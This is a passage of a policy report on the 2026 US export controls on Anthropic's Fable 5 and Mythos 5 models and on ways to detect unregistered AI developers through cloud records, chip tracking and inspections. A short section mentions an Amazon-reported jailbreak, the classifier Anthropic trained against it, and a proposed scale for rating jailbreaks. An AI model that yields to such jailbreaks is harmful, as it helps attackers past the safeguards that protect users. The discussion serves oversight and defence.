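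The order was also much broader than the rule Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

Lutnick's other legal basis was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public as that statute requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

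Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. A court might have settled the matter, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a judge to block.

### What Anthropic could not check

Anthropic later said that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It also said that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Checking their passports would not have been enough, because the export rules don't treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. To clear a German citizen with permanent residence, for example, Anthropic would also have needed her immigration papers.

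Business accounts were even harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that foreign employees and contractors could reach the models through company software and automated agents. For example, an American hospital might use a software firm's scheduling tool that sends requests to Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud. If a Filipino nurse on a work visa asks the tool to move an appointment, Amazon can see the software firm's account and the software firm can see a hospital login, but only the hospital knows about the visa. The hospital would have to pass that fact through the software firm and Amazon to Anthropic before the model replied.

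The hospital might not know that it was using Fable 5. Some tools switch automatically to a developer's newest model, so its nurses could have started using Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone there deciding to.

American employers have much of the missing information because federal law requires them to record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could have asked its business customers to certify which of their employees were eligible. This wouldn't have covered contractors or the customers' own customers, but it would have let many American companies keep their access.

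Some companies imposed their own, cruder limits. JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Blocking an office is easy, but a foreign national who works in New York keeps access while an American who works in Hong Kong loses it. Anthropic announced that it would start verifying the identity of certain users to better comply with future export rules, according to Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models*.

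### From the person to the employer

Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed approved organisations in an appendix, Annex A. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to those organisations, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The order of 12 June still applied to everyone else.

The effect is easiest to see with a few invented users of Mythos 5.

| User | Licence needed from 12 June? | Licence needed from 26 June? |
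|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a listed bank in New York | No | No |
| Indian citizen on a work visa, employed by the same bank | Yes | No |
| Indian citizen on a work visa, working there for an unlisted contractor | Yes | Apparently yes |
| US citizen at an unlisted hospital in Ohio | No | No |
| French citizen at an unlisted power company in Lyon | Yes | Yes |

None of the five could use Mythos 5 between 12 and 26 June. From 26 June Anthropic could restore access for the first two without asking either for a passport. It only had to match about a hundred names to accounts, many of which it already managed through Glasswing.

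The order had never required a licence to give an American in the United States access to Mythos 5, because that isn't an export. But Anthropic restored the model only to organisations the government had approved. Rules written to keep foreigners out therefore also excluded American organisations that weren't on the list, and these had no obvious way to gain access.

Contractors are a significant gap in the quoted part of the letter, which covers "employees". A listed bank could have needed a licence to let foreign specialists use the model if it hired them as contractors. Large companies hand much of their security work to outside firms, and the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April had used a contractor's credentials. The quoted part also doesn't make clear whether a listed company's foreign subsidiaries count as part of the company.

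The list also did little to reduce the danger Lutnick had described. A foreign intelligence officer with a job at a listed bank could use Mythos 5 without the licence that a Canadian nurse at an unlisted hospital would need. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Perhaps officials trusted the listed organisations to supervise their own staff, which is sensible for a bank with a large security department, but journalists quoted nothing about checks on how well each employer did this.

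### The users who kept an older Mythos

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but apparently not the earlier Mythos Preview. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that around 200 organisations, including the US government, could use Mythos Preview by June. The industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed they still had access. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that banks and other technology firms also still had access, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*.

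The order did not cover the Preview, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent military risk, since the Preview had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Restricted access does not seem to explain the omission. Anthropic had chosen the organisations that used the Preview, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had gone only to chosen partners.

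Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was about to admit the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to Glasswing. Bloomberg later reported that by 19 June Anthropic had told ENISA it would not get access. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to any access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

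An American company that had joined early could therefore keep using Mythos Preview to search its software for flaws, while the agency that helps protect 27 countries could not start. If the agency's invitation was for the Preview, the wording of the order doesn't explain this difference. Anthropic may have been unwilling to add a foreign body to any Mythos programme while it was negotiating with Commerce. The company declined to tell Bloomberg about individual members' access.

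### Who picked the customers

Descriptions of Annex A differ. Anthropic referred to US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, also mentioned government agencies. The figure of more than 100 organisations comes from journalists and an unnamed source, not an official statement. The same source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the list included many Fortune 500 companies and that many of those approved already belonged to Glasswing.

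If so, officials may have started with Anthropic's customers and removed some, which would explain how the government approved so many organisations in two weeks. This is a guess, because Commerce did not explain its criteria. However, Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

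John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected that nobody knew how officials had picked the companies or why they had excluded everyone else. He thought this gave the government too much power and raised doubts about the rule of law. His complaint is strong because a company that doesn't know the criteria can't correct a mistake about itself, and a rival's place on the list might be worth a great deal.

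The government had some excuse for moving quickly. A public application process might have taken months, during which the operators of power grids and banks couldn't have used Mythos 5 to find their own weaknesses. Kate Koren, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who used to work at Commerce, called the list a practical interim step. She also warned that it didn't settle how companies could release new models widely, and that delay would help China catch up.

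OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 at the government's request to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", and it shared the partners' details with officials. Semafor describes the partners as government-approved, but Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as saying that their participation "has been shared with the government". That wording doesn't imply that officials could change the list, and it is unclear whether they removed anyone.

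OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI presented the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked out a repeatable process with the administration. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

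### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick set three conditions for lifting the controls, according to a letter seen by Reuters and cited in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In public he wrote only that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

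The duty to report malicious activity could matter most to customers, because Anthropic has promised to pass on at least some of what it learns about misuse. Neither its post nor the reported conditions specify whether Anthropic must name the users involved.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It said the classifier worked in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so the settlement affects ordinary programmers too. Some users complained within days that the model had become worse.

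The value of Anthropic's other promises is harder to judge. The company said it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, show them its reports on misuse before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It acknowledged that its list of promises combined new proposals with existing work. Anthropic had already been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years, so it was partly promising to continue what it was doing.

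Anthropic never conceded that the jailbreak was serious. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown if the government had accepted a developer's scoring of its own model.

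### The list after June

Annex A had legal force for four days. After Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, so an exemption from the licence had no effect.

In practice the selection continued after the controls ended. When Anthropic announced their end, it said it was still coordinating with the government to expand Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners. In September it released the successor, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic has not said whether officials can veto a partner, but it has a reason to consult them because Lutnick can bring the controls back.

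ENISA got Mythos 5 on or shortly before 10 September, ten weeks after the controls ended. The licence can't have been the only obstacle. Anthropic and the EU had been arguing since late May about what kind of access the agency should have, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. Techzine reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original Mythos, didn't get the new version either, according to an unnamed source.

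As of December 2026, neither Commerce nor Anthropic appears to have published Annex A. Several news organisations saw and quoted the letter but didn't reproduce the names. Outsiders therefore can't check whether every organisation on the list defends critical infrastructure, or whether officials left out an obvious candidate.

Commerce has since used a more open procedure for a related problem. In November BIS issued the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published its full text and gave the public 60 days to comment. Under the rule, foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule covers chips rather than models, so it doesn't settle whether using Fable 5 is an export.

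## Finding developers and users missing from the registry

An official who doubts a registry entry can ask the registrant for training logs, hardware bills and an interview with the engineers. The official can't start that way with a company that never filed, and must first discover that the company exists, then show that it meets the conditions for registering.

Fenwick, the invented developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations without telling anyone, would still have left traces. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it needed 100,000 chips for about 145 days, which would cost almost $700 million to rent. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, someone supplied Fenwick with 140 megawatts of electricity. An official who compared records of the chips, spending or electricity with the register might notice that Fenwick was missing. But an official who found nothing would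 struggle to tell whether the register was complete or the search had been too narrow.

### Records that could expose Fenwick

| Record | What it can reveal | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and serial numbers | Who bought enough hardware for a large run | Chipmakers, server builders, export officials | Resold and smuggled chips, and what owners do with them |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents enough hardware for a large run | Cloud companies | Developers with their own data centres, and customers who split their orders |
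| Power use and satellite images | Where the large data centres are | Utilities, satellite companies | Who uses a site, and for what |
| Published models | Developers that release or describe their work | Anyone with an internet connection | Models that stay inside a company |
| Financial filings | Revenue and spending on hardware | Securities regulators, tax authorities | Most details of private companies |
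| Whistleblowers' reports | Deliberate concealment | Employees and suppliers | Companies where nobody talks |

Published models are the easiest place to start. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of models that lists their training compute. In an afternoon, an official in New York could sort the table and check whether the developer of each model above 10^26 operations is on the state's register. Developers often keep the true figure secret, so a company near the threshold might fall on either side of it. Fenwick would show up once it released a product, but not if it used its model only to trade shares.

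Financial filings can help show whether a developer meets the other half of New York's test, $500 million in revenue. Listed companies publish their revenue and equipment spending, but private companies usually don't. Tax officials may know a private company's revenue, but secrecy rules may stop them from sharing it. Even detailed accounts rarely separate the chips used to train a model from those used to answer customers' questions.

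A very large data centre is hard to hide. Researchers estimate the size of such centres from building permits and satellite pictures of their cooling equipment, and a utility knows how much power it delivers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could use this information to find a data centre, but not to tell which of its tenants was training a model or whether the chips were mining cryptocurrency instead.

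Employees know what the chips are for, so a whistleblower can supply information that the other records lack. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. The government would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers couldn't fire the person who made it. The bill still needed House approval after the Senate vote.

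The same percentages would make a poor reward in New York. A developer that went unregistered for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, so an informer would get between $36,500 and $109,500. Many AI engineers earn more than that in a year, and one who reported an employer might lose shares worth far more.

### Estimating how many are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many names are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to count fish, and census offices use it to estimate how many people they missed.

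Suppose a registry names 40 developers and an independent source, such as a list of large chip buyers, names 30. If 24 developers appear on both lists, the source found 24 of the 40 registered developers, or 60 percent. If it was equally good at finding unregistered ones, its 30 names are 60 percent of all developers, and the total is:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Ten developers are therefore unregistered. The official already has the names of six, which are in the source but not the registry. The other four are on neither list. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the total between 46 and 55.

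The estimate can be far too low when the same companies hide from both sources. Suppose there are 70 developers, and 20 of them buy their chips through front companies and ignore the registration law. Those 20 appear on neither list, so the official still counts 40 developers on the registry, 30 on the other list and 24 on both, and estimates a total of 50. The official therefore thinks 10 developers are unregistered, when the true number is 30. This failure is likely because a company that wants to avoid the registry has good reason to avoid the other list too.

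A source can also make the estimate too high. If the 30 names came from investigators who look for evaders, perhaps only 12 would be on the registry. The formula would then give 100 developers, far too many, because the investigators were much better at finding unregistered companies than registered ones. Clerical mistakes also raise the estimate. If three of the 24 companies on both lists had bought their chips under a subsidiary's name and the official didn't recognise them, the overlap would fall to 21 and the estimate would rise to 57.

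A third list helps if it depends on a different kind of evidence. A company that buys chips through a front company may still need a huge electricity connection, so a power company's records are a better addition than a second list of chip buyers. However, a developer that has avoided every list still can't be counted, however many lists there are.

New York probably doesn't need the formula, because it may have fewer than a dozen large frontier developers and an official could investigate each suspected omission. The method would be more useful for a registry of data centres or cloud customers, with hundreds of names to compare.

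### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

Most AI developers rent their computing power, so a few large cloud companies already have a list of many of them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed requiring those companies to verify their customers' identities. At the time, American cloud providers had no duty to do this before renting out advanced chips.

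The scheme relies on the way cloud companies charge. They bill by the hour for each chip, so they can easily work out how many operations a customer has used. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold around the training compute of GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. Before a customer crossed it, the provider would have to:

- identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check the details against government records;
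- ask in general terms what the computing power was for;
- watch for changes in use that didn't fit the answer;
- keep records, and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile to the government.

The profile might include companies that have unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, or that request much more computing power than the leading models need. The scheme's main attraction is that the provider wouldn't have to read the customer's code or data. Few AI companies would accept a provider that inspected their models.

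Training a model and serving one to customers can both keep thousands of chips busy, so heavy chip use alone doesn't show which a customer is doing. Egan and Heim thought that how a customer wanted its chips connected, and its pattern of usage hours, might help distinguish the two, though these clues would not be conclusive.

Providers would report only high-risk customers, so Fenwick could pass every check as an ordinary American company and never appear in a government file. A scheme meant to find unregistered developers should require providers to report every customer above the threshold, even if they give only a name and a total. An official could compare such a short report with a register in minutes.

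Splitting the work between providers is a more serious weakness. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, and a developer rents 4,000 chips for 60 days from each of three companies. Under the usual assumptions, each company would record about 8.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, although the total would be 2.5 × 10^25. The developer wouldn't need a fast connection between the three, because it could train at one company for two months, copy the partly trained model to the next and continue there.

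Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to find customers who use more than one provider, though they warned that American competition law might restrict what rivals could tell each other. They suggested a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing any of the others. It would work well if a customer used the same name with every provider, but it would miss a customer that used a different shell company with each one, because the customer lists would have no name in common.

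The largest omission is developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, which can train a model without renting chips. Egan and Heim left open the possibility of extending the scheme to such companies, which would then monitor themselves. Self-monitoring would produce records for an inspector to examine later, but a company that had decided not to register could also decide not to keep them.

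Regulators would also have to enforce the reporting rules. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade after Congress created them. In 1985, regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from banks rose sharply. Egan and Heim used this example to warn against expecting cloud companies to comply just because a rule exists.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

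In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a US version in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to tell the Commerce Department when one wanted to train a large model that might help with cyber-attacks. It would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services, since a hacker who rents from a reseller may never deal with the American company.

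Cloud companies had told the bureau that they normally asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment. The Record reported that they opposed the plan, arguing that it would be expensive and that skilled attackers would get past it with fake identities. The objection about fake identities is fair for a small account opened for an afternoon, but weaker for a customer who wants thousands of chips for months, because they usually negotiate a contract and pay large invoices from a bank account.

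The 2024 proposal was aimed at foreign hackers and would have done little for a register like New York's. Its duties would have applied only to foreign customers, so providers wouldn't have had to verify Fenwick or report its training run.

Commerce doesn't appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still classed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then the duty to report training runs had lost its legal basis, because President Trump had revoked the Biden order it came from. The identity checks came from a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021. In January 2026 a draft House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have required Commerce to impose such checks, which suggests they weren't already in force.

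The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since approached the problem through rules on chips. A January 2026 rule makes applicants for certain export licences list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places. The rule on remote access that followed in November goes further by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA. Under the assumptions used here, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to much smaller customers than New York's law does.

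Data centres that share work count as one, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre bought years ago, if it starts renting them to a restricted company. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia therefore has a strong commercial reason to know its customers, even if no American official ever visits.

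| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Proposed rule, January 2024 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Cloud providers | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Data centres with controlled chips, and their suppliers |
| Which customers | Any above the threshold | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or parents in China and other listed countries |
| Threshold | Total operations, near GPT-4's | None for identity checks | About 750 H100 chips |
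| Status in December 2026 | Not adopted | Apparently unfinished | In effect, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The November rule may be challenged in court because it departs from BIS's older advice on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed new authority. According to Latham & Watkins, the House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

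*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the Senate's text covers customers who rent raw computing power but not those who train a model on a managed platform, where the cloud company runs much of the software. A developer could therefore avoid the law by buying the managed service, which is also more convenient.

### Following the chips

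Chips are easier to count than models because nobody can copy a chip. Each has a serial number, and few companies make the most advanced ones. An official who knew who owned every chip would notice Fenwick's 100,000.

AI chips usually become hard to trace after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but many pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers around the world. American export filings record what a company shipped, not what the buyer still has, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

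Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they were processing. Developers would keep detailed logs of every training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the saved records and ask the owner which declared run had produced them, then repeat a small part of that run to check the answer. A record that matched no declared run would reveal hidden training. The scheme requires secure chips and an almost complete list of their owners, and nobody has put it into practice.

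Recent proposals address the simpler problem of checking where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, then ask owners at random to send particular chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time. If a tenth of an owner's chips were missing, requests for 30 random chips would include at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time.

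This would be less disruptive than it sounds. In a study of 1,056 advanced chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults, so data centres already know how to swap chips. However, embassy staff would have to learn to recognise fakes, because a smuggler could peel the serial number off a missing chip and stick it on a cheaper one.

Prosecutors allege that smugglers have already done something similar. According to an indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels to replace equipment that had gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch the machines on and check the identity of the people showing them round. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026)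 explores whether a chip can be recognised by its own characteristics, which would be harder to fake than a label.

An owner can also prove roughly where a chip is without moving it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore should receive a reply from a chip in southern Malaysia within a few milliseconds, while a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26.

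A slow reply proves very little, because the owner could have delayed it or sent it by a long route. Internet traffic rarely travels in a straight line, so the checker must allow for some extra delay, and a smuggler with a fast private connection could use that allowance to make a chip seem closer. The method cannot locate a chip while it is in a crate or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who took over the trusted servers could falsify the measurements.

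They estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size. Estimates of the time needed have fallen: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such a system would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald include it among the measures that could work in about a year.

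### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, the leaders of both chambers agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as did the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but the act was not yet law.

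The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose location signals, and the committee's text also allows inspections or inventories. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, though the quoted wording would let Commerce choose random dates. The committee's version also required rules on reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of user. Those reports could matter more than the location signals, because they would keep a list of owners up to date.

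The industry's technical objection to chip tracking has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could do what the act required, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing. But Nvidia has since announced that it will require foreign "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out AI chips, to use software that can report where their processors are for government audits.

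The act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would help find chips that have gone to China but would do much less to find an unregistered developer in the United States. The Biden order's reports on large computing clusters were the closest the country came to a domestic list, and they ended when the order did.

### Inspecting sites at random

When records can't narrow the search, officials may have to choose sites and visit them. Suppose 200 data centres are large enough for a restricted training run, and five secretly host one. Inspectors have time for 20 visits and choose the sites at random.

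It is easiest to work out the chance that they miss all five. The first hidden site has a 180 in 200 chance of being among the sites they don't visit. If it is, 179 of the remaining 199 places are also unvisited, and so on:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 = 0.587

The inspectors would find at least one site hiding a run about 41 percent of the time. To raise the chance to 90 percent, they would have to visit 74 sites, more than a third of the total. If only one site were hiding a run, 20 visits would find it 10 percent of the time.

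If the inspectors drew a new set of 20 sites every three months and the hidden runs stayed where they were, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one within a year. Other records help even more. If power bills and chip sales let officials rule out 150 of the sites without excluding any of the five with hidden runs, 20 visits to the remaining 50 would find at least one hidden run 93 percent of the time.

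These figures hold only if an inspector always recognises a hidden run. If a developer could fool the inspector three times in ten, perhaps with innocent-looking records, the original 41 percent would fall to about 31. The hidden sites must also be among the 200. Nuclear inspectors who concentrated on Iraq's declared facilities missed a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and randomly sampling those facilities would not have led them to undeclared ones.

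### Training that leaves smaller traces

All these methods work best when training takes a huge amount of hardware. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, as in the earlier example, a run that takes 20,000 chips for 145 days today would take 2,500 after three years and 625 after five. That many chips would be below the threshold in the November rule. They would also use less than a megawatt, about as much as a large office building, so satellite pictures would be useless for finding them.

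Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. Lowering it would keep dangerous models within the scheme, but each reduction would also bring in more harmless customers, since many companies use a few hundred chips for ordinary work. Officials would eventually need evidence of what a model can do, which cloud billing records don't contain.

Distilling another company's model leaves even less evidence, because the copier's chip purchases and electricity bills may look ordinary. The best evidence is in the logs of the company whose model was copied. Anthropic says it used such logs to detect thousands of fraudulent accounts. A company that suspects someone of copying its model could report them to the registry. But if the copier learns from a model that anyone can download, it does all the work on its own computers, and no other company has logs to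 examine.

A developer could also spread one training run over many sites. Normally the chips exchange results after every step, so engineers put them close together. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. This cut communication about 500-fold in their tests. A year later the start-up Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents.

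By the usual rule of thumb, that model took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of New York's threshold, so it doesn't prove that a developer could secretly train a frontier model this way. A run of 10^26 operations would still need thousands of chips, and somebody would have sold them. But a power company would see 20 modest customers instead of one enormous one. The November rule sensibly counts linked data centres together, though it can help only once an official discovers the link.

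### Models that anyone can download

A user registry works only while the company that keeps it also controls the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, remove its safeguards and share it. The developer can't list these users, and they don't need approval.

How long a registry of users stays useful therefore depends on how soon an open model matches the restricted one. The leading open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of ability. They are further behind in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. The strongest open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had used other researchers' data to estimate a general gap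 of four to eight months.

The real gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November 2026. If open models stayed six to seven months behind in cyber skill, one would roughly match it in May or June 2027. If the true gap were twice as long, that would happen around the end of 2027. Neither date is reliable, because the gap is an average over many tests and a leading open developer could stop publishing its weights at any time. Still, on these estimates, a user registry for one model would be useful for perhaps six months to a year.

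That is enough time to do some good. If maintainers repair a flaw found with GPT-6 Cyber before next summer, an open model can't exploit it on an updated computer. The registry also remains useful after an open model catches up if OpenAI has released something stronger by then, since the restrictions can move to the new model.

Restrictions on the old model would be harder to justify, since criminals could download an equally capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic should compare each restricted function with the best open model every few months, and relax the checks when the open model performs nearly as well. Many published models will also run on a single server with eight chips, which would cost $16 an hour at the rental price used earlier. None of the cloud schemes would treat someone renting that server as a large customer.

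## Declarations exchanged between states

A state that wants to know what weapons or data centres a rival has must usually negotiate for a declaration, a formal statement of what the rival holds, and then negotiate again for the right to check it. No government can fine another for failing to declare something, the way New York can fine a developer that doesn't register. Governments have negotiated declarations and checks for decades with missiles, chemical weapons and bomb-grade uranium, with very mixed results.

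### Counting missiles under New START

The New START treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from February 2011. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

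Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other their weapon totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base twice a year. These figures supplemented what the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes as an extensive database of the weapons' numbers, types and locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, so an inspector could compare a particular missile with its entry. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory at Votkinsk, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. By early 2023 the two countries had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications.

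Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors named the base only after they had landed in the country. Their hosts then declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. If a base had 40 missiles and four of the declared counts were false, one visit had only a 10 percent chance of exposing a false count. But the base's commander couldn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, and the U.S. State Department thought the risk of being caught could deter false declarations.

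The declarations could be complete under the treaty and still leave out many weapons. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Warheads in storage and short-range weapons didn't count at all. American officials estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 of the short-range weapons.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. On 28 February 2023 it told the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data. The United States began withholding its own data in March and its notifications in June. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and expired on 5 February 2026.

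Russia's suspension of New START showed how much verification had depended on the declarations. In its last data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. American officials had high confidence that it did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but they thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of the year, and they couldn't certify that it had complied. Satellites and spies were enough to rule out a large breach, but officials needed declarations and inspections to rule out a small one. The State Department conceded that even these would have left some doubt.

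### Syria's repeated corrections

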